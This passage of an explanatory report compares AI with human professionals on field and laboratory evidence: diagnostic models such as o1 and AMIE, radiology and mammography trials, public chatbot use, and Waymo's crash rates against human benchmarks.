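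On arrival, when the least information was available, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for the two physicians. By admission, the scores were 82% for o1 and 79% and 70% for the physicians. With 76 patients, o1's lead over the better physician was about nine cases on arrival and two at admission. The lead on arrival is worth taking seriously, particularly since early mistakes can misdirect a patient's care, but the lead at admission could easily be chance. Two physicians are also a very small sample of the profession.

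This design removes one of the main objections to Microsoft's test. The patients weren't chosen for being good puzzles, and the records had the gaps and clutter of ordinary medical notes. It is still a laboratory comparison, because both sides read the records afterwards and neither treated anyone. The physicians couldn't see that a patient was grey and sweating, or ask again about a pain that didn't fit. The AI couldn't either, but only the physicians lost information they normally have and rely on.

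The AI's success also depended partly on the staff who had questioned and examined the patients and recorded what mattered. A system working alone would have to gather that information itself. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a summary for clinicians, therefore treats such models as a source of second opinions until studies test them on patients during their care. The model's age, however, biases the result against AI, because o1 was well behind the best available systems by the time the study appeared.

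Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) had to gather the information itself. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu et al., 2025), trained actors played patients in 159 scenarios from Canada, Britain and India. Each actor had one typed consultation with AMIE and another with one of 20 primary care physicians, in random order and without being told which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians'. Specialists who read the transcripts rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26, which included how well it listened and showed concern.

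The use of text chat is the weakest part of this comparison, as Tu and colleagues acknowledge. Doctors normally hear and see their patients, and few are professional typists, whereas AMIE had been trained on many written medical conversations. Ratings of warmth are particularly doubtful, because a model can produce three considerate paragraphs in the time a doctor needs to type one short sentence. Firestone's species-fair comparisons are meant to solve this problem. A fairer trial would have let the physicians speak, or at least given them weeks of practice with the chat.

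The chat format probably explains less of AMIE's advantage in diagnosis than of its advantage in bedside manner, which makes the diagnostic advantage more convincing. Tu and colleagues had AMIE make diagnoses from the physicians' conversations, and it did about as well as it had from its own. So the physicians had gathered enough information through the chat, but AMIE drew better conclusions from it.

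### The dispute over AI working alone

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay in which Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla went well beyond these results. They argued that AI already "rivals or outperforms licensed physicians" at five mental tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect AI alone to surpass both physicians and physicians working with AI at these tasks, and think it will be ready for some real clinical work by 2030. They worded this more carefully than some of the coverage did, concluding that the prospect is "unsettling but seems probable", as quoted by epocrates.

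*Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI* has some authors who would profit if its argument turned out to be right. According to the newsletter Fitt Insider, Vinod Khosla backs OpenAI and Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a health technology company. But Vinod Khosla also discloses in the essay that he has invested in a primary care company that his son helped found. Its doctors oversee AI assistants, an arrangement the essay expects to lose out, so that investment could suffer if the essay is right. The essay's most prominent critic, John Whyte, heads the American Medical Association, which represents doctors. These interests are a reason to check the evidence on both sides, but they don't refute anyone's argument.

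The essay's most surprising claim is that a doctor who checks an AI's work may make it worse. The arithmetic shows when this would happen. Checking helps if the doctor corrects more of the AI's mistakes than they introduce by overruling right answers. If the AI is right with probability *a*, the doctor corrects a share *r* of its errors and wrongly overturns a share *w* of its right answers, then the team's accuracy is:

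team = a − a·w + (1 − a)·r

A doctor and an AI working together beat the AI alone only if w < r(1 − a)/a, where a is the AI's accuracy, r is the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and w is the share of its correct answers that the doctor overturns. Suppose the doctor corrects 30% of the AI's errors. If the AI is right half the time, the doctor can overturn up to 30% of its correct answers before the team does worse than the AI alone. At 83% accuracy the limit is about 6%, and at 95% it is below 2%. As the AI improves, a doctor whose judgement stays the same can therefore go from improving on the AI's accuracy to reducing it.

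Experiments with older models have had mixed results on whether this happens. In the study by McDuff and colleagues, the AI's own lists contained the right diagnosis 59.1% of the time, compared with 51.7% for doctors who used it. But *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors with GPT-4 did better than doctors with conventional resources and about as well as GPT-4 alone. That study tested decisions about managing patients, which often have no single right answer.

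Neither side of the dispute makes much of the maturity mismatch in these experiments. The doctors were mostly new to the tool and had never had feedback on when to trust it. Even a doctor with twenty years of practice was therefore a beginner at working with the AI. With training, doctors might learn to accept the AI's strongest answers and concentrate on the cases where it tends to fail. The essay may still be right about the eventual outcome, because each improvement in the AI makes it harder for the team to outperform the AI alone, but early results from untrained teams cannot settle the question.

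Among other objections, Whyte argues in Landymore (2026), *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper Finding AI Is Now Outperforming*, that some of the studies behind the essay were simulations rather than blinded experiments. The objection to simulations is sound as a point about maturity, because the essay draws a conclusion about care from mostly laboratory results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that nearly half of clinical AI studies still rely on simulated scenarios. Simulated studies can also be blinded, though, as the AMIE study was. Its weakness as evidence about clinics comes from its use of actors and a chat window.

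The simulation objection also applies to the doctors' scores. The actors' visits to Chinese clinics showed that doctors, too, are less accurate at work than in tests, so laboratory evidence could exaggerate or understate the AI's lead. Whyte also cites more specific evidence, a February study in which members of the public struggled to get what they needed from chatbots. This suggests that the AI's score may fall sharply when the person supplying the information is neither a doctor nor an actor with a script.

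Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, raises an objection that would apply even to a perfectly matched comparison. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, he points out that hospitals have spent decades measuring processes, such as whether a doctor ordered the recommended test, and have learned that better processes don't always make patients healthier. He mentions a trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI support improved the written diagnoses and treatment plans but not the rate of treatment failure. Even an AI in its tenth year of ordinary use could score well on a measure that has little to do with patients' health. The objection also applies to doctors, because much of the evidence that they provide good care consists of the same measures.

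Ranji also asks for real-world comparisons that measure safety and patients' experience. That part of the objection is about maturity, as is the lack of rules on who pays for care without a clinician and who is liable when it goes wrong. Professions built up such rules over generations of mistakes. Their absence makes an AI less ready to work alone, though it doesn't make its diagnoses less accurate.

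Other objections do not depend on how developed the AI is. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, Whyte asked whether anybody with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. He also doubted that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine, which he called an art. The first objection is about what patients would accept, which could change even if the AI did not, and the second is about what a doctor's job includes. Emanuel and the Khoslas had limited their claim to mental tasks, so they could accept that a patient in an emergency needs somebody to insert a drip or hold a hand, and still maintain that a machine should make the diagnosis.

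## What changes when medical AI moves from tests to patients?

Very little of the evidence on medical AI comes from clinical practice. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,609 peer-reviewed studies of these models published between January 2022 and September 2025. Language models helped find and sort the studies.

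| What the model worked on | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40% |
| Exam-style tasks | 1,704 | 37% |
| Real-world patient data | 1,048 | 23% |

Only 19 of the 1,048 real-world studies were prospective randomised trials, in which researchers plan the study in advance and randomly assign who gets the AI. That is about one in 240 of all the studies in the review. The 23% also overstates how much of the research took place in the field. A model that reads old hospital records uses real patient data, but if nobody's care depends on its answer, the result is still laboratory performance. The emergency department study of OpenAI's o1 was of this kind.

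The review also counted 1,046 direct comparisons between models and people. The models did better in 33% of them, and the result depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the people had. Some of the other 67% were presumably too close to call, so they can't all be counted as wins for people. At least a quarter of the studies had samples of fewer than 30, and with 30 cases a system that is right 80% of the time could easily score anywhere from about 65% to 95%. Most of the models are also out of date, so the 33% is better read as a past result than as a measure of current models.

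Trials are becoming more common. In November 2024, *Large language models in medicine* (Omar, Nadkarni and colleagues) found five published trials and 22 under way. An earlier review by Bedi and colleagues, summarised in *Large language models in healthcare quality management*, found that only 5% of 519 studies had used real patient data. The reviews used different inclusion criteria, so the growth from 5% to 23% is only a rough indication.

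Evidence that medical AI helps patients was scarce even before language models. Yin, Ngiam and Teo (2021), in *Role of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Real-Life Clinical Practice*, searched a decade of research up to May 2020 and found 51 studies of AI that clinicians or patients had used, 13 of them randomised trials. Only 14 of the 51 measured patient outcomes. In 2026, the cardiologist Eric Topol said there is "very little evidence for LLMs benefiting patients or doctors for health outcomes", as quoted by Marcus in *Have LLMs improved patient outcomes?*. But with so few trials, the lack of evidence for benefits is only weak evidence that they don't exist.

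### How many more bleeds does the AI miss?

Several companies sell AI that checks CT scans for bleeding inside the skull and alerts a radiologist when it finds any. The 2025 meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* combined 45 studies of such systems and compared benchmark results with results in clinical use. Mean sensitivity was lower in clinical use, by 0.066 for research algorithms and 0.077 for commercial systems.

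Sensitivity is the share of real cases caught, so a fall of 0.066 means 66 more missed cases among every 1,000 patients who have a bleed, and a fall of 0.077 means 77 more. The meta-analysis also gives the commercial drop as 8.1% of the starting value, which implies that sensitivity fell from about 95% to about 87%. Missed bleeds per 1,000 would then have risen from around 50 to around 126, about two and a half times as many.

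In the meta-analysis's example of a busy emergency department, 15% of patients who have a head scan have a bleed. At that rate, 1,000 scans include 150 bleeds, and the commercial system misses about 12 more of them than its benchmark score would suggest. Its specificity, the share of patients without a bleed who are correctly classified as not having one, also fell by 0.032, which produces about 27 extra false alarms among the other 850 patients. This drop is smaller but causes more errors because most people who have a head scan don't have a bleed. However, a missed bleed is usually far more serious than a false alarm.

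The loss was larger than average for one dangerous type of bleed, epidural haemorrhage, in which blood collects between the skull and the brain's outer covering. Patients often need urgent surgery. Commercial systems' sensitivity to these bleeds was 0.134 lower in clinical use. Epidural haemorrhages make up only around 2% to 5% of bleeds in most datasets, so developers have few examples to train on. In clinical use the products also failed to process between 1.9% and 5.2% of scans, a fault that a test on clean stored images would probably not reveal.

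These figures are less reliable than their three decimal places suggest. The meta-analysis compared benchmark studies with separate studies from clinics, so the 0.077 reflects both the effect of moving into a clinic and differences between products and hospitals. Kwong and colleagues measured the same kidney model in both settings, which gives cleaner evidence of a drop, but only for one model.

The studies are also little help in measuring how much radiologists' own performance drops, because many used radiologists' reports as the answer key. If the AI spots a bleed that the reporting radiologist missed, such a study records a false alarm for the AI and no error for the radiologist. A hospital that compared the AI's 87% with an assumed 100% for its staff would be wrongly treating those reports as error-free.

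Even with this drop, the AI may be worth having. In clinical use, according to the meta-analysis, the average time from arrival to a treatment decision fell from 92 to 68 minutes, and staff learned of critical cases after 32 minutes instead of 75. A radiologist still reads every scan and can find a bleed that the AI missed, though perhaps later if other scans were moved ahead of it. A hospital needs to know whether radiologists do better with the AI than without it, which neither sensitivity figure measures.

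### Eye screening in Thailand

A well-known early example of AI struggling in clinics is Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness in people with diabetes. On stored photographs, it had done about as well as eye specialists. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google then studied its use by nurses in 11 Thai clinics and published their findings in 2020. Some clinics had no room dark enough for good photographs, and the system rejected about a fifth of the roughly 1,800 images. Patients whose images it rejected could have to travel to see a specialist. The nurses also had to upload each image, so patients waited longer where the internet connection was slow.

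Few of these problems were diagnostic errors. The developers had set the system to refuse doubtful images because a wrong answer could cause someone to lose their sight. Its accuracy on the images it accepted could therefore stay high while it was of no use to about one patient in five. Field results for such a system need to include the people it turns away. Yin and colleagues list a 2018 study of eye screening in ten American primary care clinics that already did this, reporting the share of patients with usable images as well as sensitivity and specificity.

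A larger study in Thailand's national screening programme, which Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues published in 2022, was much more favourable to the AI. Among more than 7,600 patients, the system caught about 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with about 85% for retina specialists looking at the same photographs. Specificity was around 95% for both. The two studies are compatible because the system could judge a usable photograph at least as well as a specialist, but dim rooms and slow connections limited how many patients benefited. Citing only the first study means judging the AI by its worst months in the clinics, and the second alone leaves out much of the work needed to get a usable photograph.

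### When members of the public use the chatbot

Unlike nurses, people who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms may not know what information it needs. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people medical scenarios drawn from a set of ten and asked them to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do about it. They randomly assigned each participant either to get help from one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to join a control group, whose members could use any source they liked.

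When tested on the scenarios without a human user, the models on average named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

In UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary on the study, the surgeon Gezzer Ortega lists three ways the conversations went wrong: people gave incomplete information, the models' answers were inconsistent or people misunderstood them, and people didn't always act on correct advice. For example, someone with a sudden, severe headache might tell the chatbot only that their head hurts. The model may then suggest a painkiller and rest, even if it would recognise the danger from the full story. A doctor would normally ask how quickly the pain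 came on, which the patient might not have known was important.

The loss was about 60 points for naming the condition, compared with 12 for choosing what to do. The second loss was smaller partly because the models were less accurate at that task to begin with. Even on their own, they got the action wrong in over four cases in ten, so a user who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would still often have gone wrong. The 94.9% therefore exaggerates how much the models could have helped, since knowing the name of an illness is of limited use to someone who can't tell whether to call an ambulance.

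The 34.5% figure measures how untrained people performed with an unfamiliar tool, not the AI's own diagnostic accuracy. Comparing it with a doctor's accuracy would be a mistake, since doctors are also trained to draw out what a patient leaves unsaid. The fair comparison is with the control group, and people using the models did no better than that group. The study was also a laboratory test, closer to real use than an exam but with invented illnesses. Real patients can feel where it hurts and have more reason to be careful, but they may also be frightened or in pain, so their results could be better or worse.

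All three models date from 2024, and OpenAI, for one, has released several generations since. Newer models may well ask better questions. Google's AMIE already gathered enough information from actors playing patients to diagnose them accurately. But actors learn a script, and Bean and colleagues found that neither standard medical benchmarks nor tests with simulated patients predicted the failures they saw with people. A higher exam score is therefore weak evidence that the problem has gone away. Repeating the experiment with current models would be much more informative, and Bean and colleagues recommend such testing with human users before any public release.

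### Seven minutes to read the notes

Doctors, too, work under worse conditions on an ordinary day than in a study. The unannounced actors in Chinese clinics showed how much doctors' performance can drop as a result. A British study of medical records identifies lack of time as one likely cause.

Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, had seven general practitioners write 70 realistic but invented patient records, each covering ten contacts with a practice over at least two years. GPT-4 and a doctor who hadn't written the record each summarised it in about 100 words for a clinician to read before seeing the patient. Three other doctors then rated both summaries without being told who had written which.

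The doctors' summaries scored 7.39 out of 10, slightly higher than the 7.00 for GPT-4's. GPT-4 left out important information less often but included much more unnecessary detail. Raters found 11 inaccuracies in its summaries and 12 in the doctors'.

The doctors took a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds to read and absorb a record before they began writing. A standard appointment in British general practice lasts ten minutes, so a doctor who spent that long reading would have less than three minutes to talk to the patient, examine them and agree on a treatment. GPT-4 took a median of 16 seconds per summary. Shemtob and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors may have written better summaries in the study than they could at work, and suggest that the AI might consistently outperform doctors in a live practice.

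That is a reasonable prediction, but the study didn't test it. It compared GPT-4 and doctors in the laboratory, and GPT-4 might also have done worse on real records, which have gaps and contradictions that invented ones may lack. A simple extension could measure part of the doctors' drop by giving some doctors as long as they like and others two minutes, then comparing the ratings.

Other features of the study made the doctors look better or worse than they should. Raters correctly guessed whether a doctor or the AI had written a summary about 90% of the time, so any preference for their own profession could have raised the doctors' scores. All seven doctors were also authors of the paper. But general practitioners don't normally write such summaries, so the doctors were doing an unfamiliar task after two workshops, while the researchers had tried six prompts before choosing one for GPT-4.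 GPT-4 wrote its summaries in the winter of 2023–24, so the doctors' small lead doesn't show how they would compare with a current model.

### A trial inside the screening service

A randomised trial within a working health service avoids most of these problems. The largest completed example in cancer screening is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women attending breast screening in Sweden to either standard or AI-supported screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026).

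In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, an AI system first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the lower-risk mammograms and two read those with the highest score, and the AI also marked suspicious areas for them. This cut the number of readings by 44.2%, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

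The trial is at a matched stage because both groups went through the same service during the same months. Both results reflect any tiredness, time pressure and awkward images that Swedish radiologists meet at work, and the AI group's result also reflects any trouble the software caused. Neither figure came from a laboratory, so there is no lab-to-field drop to estimate for either side. Random assignment addresses a separate problem by making the women in the two groups alike on average, and their median ages were 53.8 and 53.7.

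| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. They are often more aggressive than cancers found at screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to rule out a rate more than 20% higher with AI, and it narrowly did so, because the upper end of the interval is 18% higher.

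The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which reproduces a news release from *The Lancet*, presents the result as a 12% reduction. That is a difference of 11 women out of more than 100,000, and a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 41% of the time if AI had no effect. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes, 43 compared with 59, but Gommers and colleagues report this only descriptively.

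The rise in sensitivity is stronger evidence (p = 0.031), but it also needs careful interpretation. Radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Two large random groups should have had similar numbers of cancers, yet the total was 420 with AI support and 355 without it. AI probably helped doctors find some of the extra cancers a screening round earlier. Others may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm, and part of the difference may be chance. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding harmless cancers would raise it too. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those that hadn't spread from where they began, which makes it less likely that harmless cancers explain the whole increase. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says in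 the news release that studies of later screening rounds with the same women will help show the long-term benefits and risks.

MASAI compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't, and at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so it also wasn't a direct contest between AI and radiologists. The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD came closer to one. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI working alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.04, and one radiologist with AI detected 1.04 times as many. In Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 women. The review calculated an average across the three studies but advises against using it, because the studies addressed different questions, such as whether AI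 can replace a second reader in Sweden or support the only reader in Korea.

Even when the stages match, a result may not apply everywhere. MASAI used one type of mammography machine, one AI product and radiologists with moderate to high experience. In November 2026, England launched a much larger trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

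The software in MASAI was also old by the time the final results appeared. The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on stored mammograms. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the older one to 87.1%. For interval cancers, which screening misses, the figures were almost the same, at 44.5% for the newer version and 45.0% for the older. MASAI may therefore understate what current software can do, but perhaps not for interval cancers, where improvement would matter most.

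Language models have had less success in this kind of trial. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports the Kenyan trial that Ranji mentioned. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients but have no medical degree, to work with or without a language model's help in 16 clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial could not establish a benefit. The researchers also found no sign that the AI had harmed anyone.

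With a baseline failure rate of 2.0%, that interval ranges from about nine fewer failures per 1,000 patients to between one and two more. Most patients avoided treatment failure without the AI, so it had little room to reduce failures. Two weeks is also too short to detect some possible benefits of better diagnosis, such as catching a cancer early or controlling blood pressure for years.

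## Are self-driving cars safer than human drivers?

In the cities where Waymo runs its robotaxi service, its driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver. Most of the good evidence concerns Waymo alone, because it publishes how far its cars drive and few competitors do. Many widely quoted figures for other systems compare human-supervised or simulated cars with people driving unaided on ordinary roads.

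Humans and AI are easier to compare at a matched stage in driving than in medicine, because crashes on public streets are field performance for both and can be identified without an answer key. The main difficulty is that companies and human drivers report crashes under different rules.

### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo keeps a running comparison on its website between the crash rate of its driverless cars and a benchmark rate for human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, it covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. About nine-tenths of those miles were in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, and the rest were in Austin and Atlanta. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

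| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark rate, per million miles | Crashes expected at the benchmark rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |

Waymo reports 95% fewer of the worst crashes than average drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55 crashes. Since 55 is 95% of about 58, average drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo had 3. The other counts in the table come from the same calculation.

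Three crashes is a small sample, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the benchmark rate is exactly right. The count may also rise, because Waymo needs a police report to confirm that an injury was serious and lists a case as "unknown" until it has one. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces the company's account of a June 2026 crash in Scottsdale, Arizona, in which a speeding SUV rear-ended a Waymo waiting at a red light. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. If the police report confirms the severity, the crash will count against Waymo even though its car was stationary.

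### How Waymo adjusts the human rate

The first adjustment is to what counts as a crash. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began requiring companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, including very minor ones. Human crash rates mostly come from police reports, which leave out most scrapes. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mile per hour. Comparing all of Waymo's reported collisions with police-reported human crashes would make Waymo look much worse than it is, so the company's main results cover only crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment. It publishes comparisons for more minor crashes separately, in downloadable files.

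Some outcomes that sound objective, such as whether a car was towed, are unsuitable for comparing automated cars with human drivers. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined the federal reports on automated driving systems (ADS) from every operator. In 791 crashes only the automated car needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did, although the automated car was usually the one hit. Operators send a tow truck when a sensor breaks or a car cannot resume driving itself, even if a person could have driven it home. A comparison of tow-away crashes would therefore make the AI look less safe than it is.

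The human and robotaxi crash rates also have to use the same unit. Police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in the United States in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, an average of 1.8 per crash. Vehicles traveled 3.2 trillion miles that year, so there were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Comparing it with 1.9 would make the company's cars look nearly twice as bad relative to human drivers.

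Waymo also excludes freeway crashes and miles from the human benchmark. People crash less often per mile on freeways than on city streets, so including them would lower the benchmark rate and put Waymo at a disadvantage. Waymo then adjusts for location within each city, because its cars spend much of their time in dense districts, where human drivers crash more often. It divides the map into small areas and weights the human crash rate in each one by the share of its own miles driven there. It doesn't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

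The last adjustment is for human crashes that nobody reports. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of crashes with injuries. Police records would then contain 68% of the true number, so Waymo divides the police-reported injury rate by 0.68. Undoing this step is simple:

3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56 injury crashes per million miles

1 − 0.67 ÷ 2.56 = 74% fewer

Without the correction, the reduction falls from 82% to 74%. The lower figure probably understates the reduction, because Waymo's own count includes injuries that police might never have heard about. But the 32% is a national estimate and may be wrong for these cities. Waymo applies no such correction to the figures for airbags and serious injuries.

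Most of these steps follow a published standard, the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) makes fifteen recommendations for studies that compare automated vehicles' crash rates with people's. The group that wrote it included researchers from universities, insurers, Waymo and Waymo's then rival Cruise. Studies must deal with differences in reporting, match their units, name their data sources and dates, and state whether a human supervisor was present. Where the best method is unclear, they should choose the one that understates the automated system's safety.

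The checklist also recommends reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. Suppose one system averages 1 million miles between crashes where human drivers average 750,000, and another averages 500,000 where human drivers average 250,000. Both improve on human drivers by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

### Do outside researchers get the same answer?

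An obvious objection is that Waymo is evaluating its own safety. The law requires it to report crashes to the regulator, it lets anyone download the underlying data, and a peer-reviewed journal published its method in Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. But Kusano and colleagues chose the adjustments, and the company's data show that those choices affect the results.

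The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) accounted for unreported crashes by removing minor crashes from the automated vehicles' count, rather than adding missing crashes to the human count. They read the federal report of each automated vehicle's crash, judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and excluded 78% of 736 crashes as too minor. The remaining crashes included 64 involving driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

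Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective, but Teoh and colleagues kept the doubtful cases in Waymo's total. They also checked their decisions against the federal data, which recorded police involvement in only 68% of the crashes they had judged clearly reportable. That suggests their method counted too many crashes against Waymo.

Their results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on just two Waymo crashes. Waymo's own comparison shows a 90% reduction in injury crashes for San Francisco.

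Part of the difference comes from counting all reportable crashes instead of only those with injuries. For injuries alone, the rates in the IIHS study imply a reduction of about 76% in San Francisco. Much of the rest probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues used human crashes from the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, and found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71, or 4.56 without the correction for unreported crashes. The two studies cover different years, but even the uncorrected benchmark is more than three times the rate for the whole urban area, which suggests that adjusting for location has a much larger effect in San Francisco than the 32% correction for unreported crashes.

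The location adjustment is reasonable because driving in central San Francisco is riskier than driving in a suburb, but it makes the size of Waymo's lead depend heavily on a statistical model. Waymo's injury rate in the city, 0.67, is 47% lower than even the IIHS's unadjusted human rate of 1.27, although this comparison favours the human drivers on both location and reporting.

The IIHS study relied on Waymo for the number of miles its cars drove. Jang avoided this by comparing the kinds of crashes that automated vehicles and human drivers have, which requires no mileage data. A much smaller share of the automated vehicles' crashes involved a single vehicle or a car turning across another's path. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars ran into the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle ran into them. Among human drivers the ratio is one to one, because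 a rear-end crash normally has one vehicle that hits and one that is hit.

This can't show that automated cars crash less often, since a smaller share of one kind of crash means a larger share of another. But it agrees with Waymo's own figures, and an error in the company's mileage could not have produced it. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the benchmark rate. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected, and these now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers rear-ended Waymos only 40% less often, and that estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with no difference.

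Abrupt braking by the robotaxi could cause some of these crashes, which would make Jang's ratio of 12 to 100 too favorable to robotaxis. Jang looked for one sign of this, that automated cars were unusually likely to be stationary when hit from behind, and didn't find it.

### Drunk drivers, empty cars and remote helpers

Another objection is that the average driver is a low standard, because the human crash rate includes crashes by people who are drunk, tired, reckless or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are. Teoh and colleagues consider that a legitimate question, though a different one from how well a person could drive. Someone choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi would want a comparison with professional drivers. *Chen and Shladover* (2024), as summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability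 Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), included Uber drivers in a comparison of crash rates in San Francisco. However, Waymo says there are no public data on such drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

An invented example illustrates how much the worst drivers could affect the comparison. Suppose impaired and distracted people drove 10% of the miles and had 40% of the injury crashes. Everyone else would then have 3.77 × 0.6 ÷ 0.9 = 2.51 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 73% lower. If the correction for unreported crashes were also removed, Waymo's rate would be 61% lower.

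The age of people's cars explains little of the safety gap between Waymo and human drivers. The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those for human drivers. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than drivers in general. Compared with drivers of recent models with modern safety features, it had 86% and 90% fewer.

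Excluding freeways is fair to both sides, but it means the result doesn't cover freeway driving. The result also covers little driving in snow, because none of the cities gets much. Quartz (2026) describes the human drivers in Waymo's comparison as travelling "identical routes", but the benchmark covers only the same areas. Differences in speed limits are a particular concern. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, although almost a quarter of the human records gave no limit. Nobody has published Waymo's and human drivers' mileage by speed limit. If Waymo's cars keep to slow streets more than other drivers in the same district do, some of the reduction in injuries is due to the slower streets.

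About half the Waymos in the IIHS's crash data had nobody inside, which also lowers the number of injuries. Jang estimated the effect on severity. Among crashes bad enough to cause a clear injury, deploy an airbag or need a tow, somebody was hurt in 66% of human drivers' crashes and 28% of automated cars' crashes. Counting only automated cars with people inside raises their figure to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap. This correction is only approximate, because occupied trips may also take different routes at different times.

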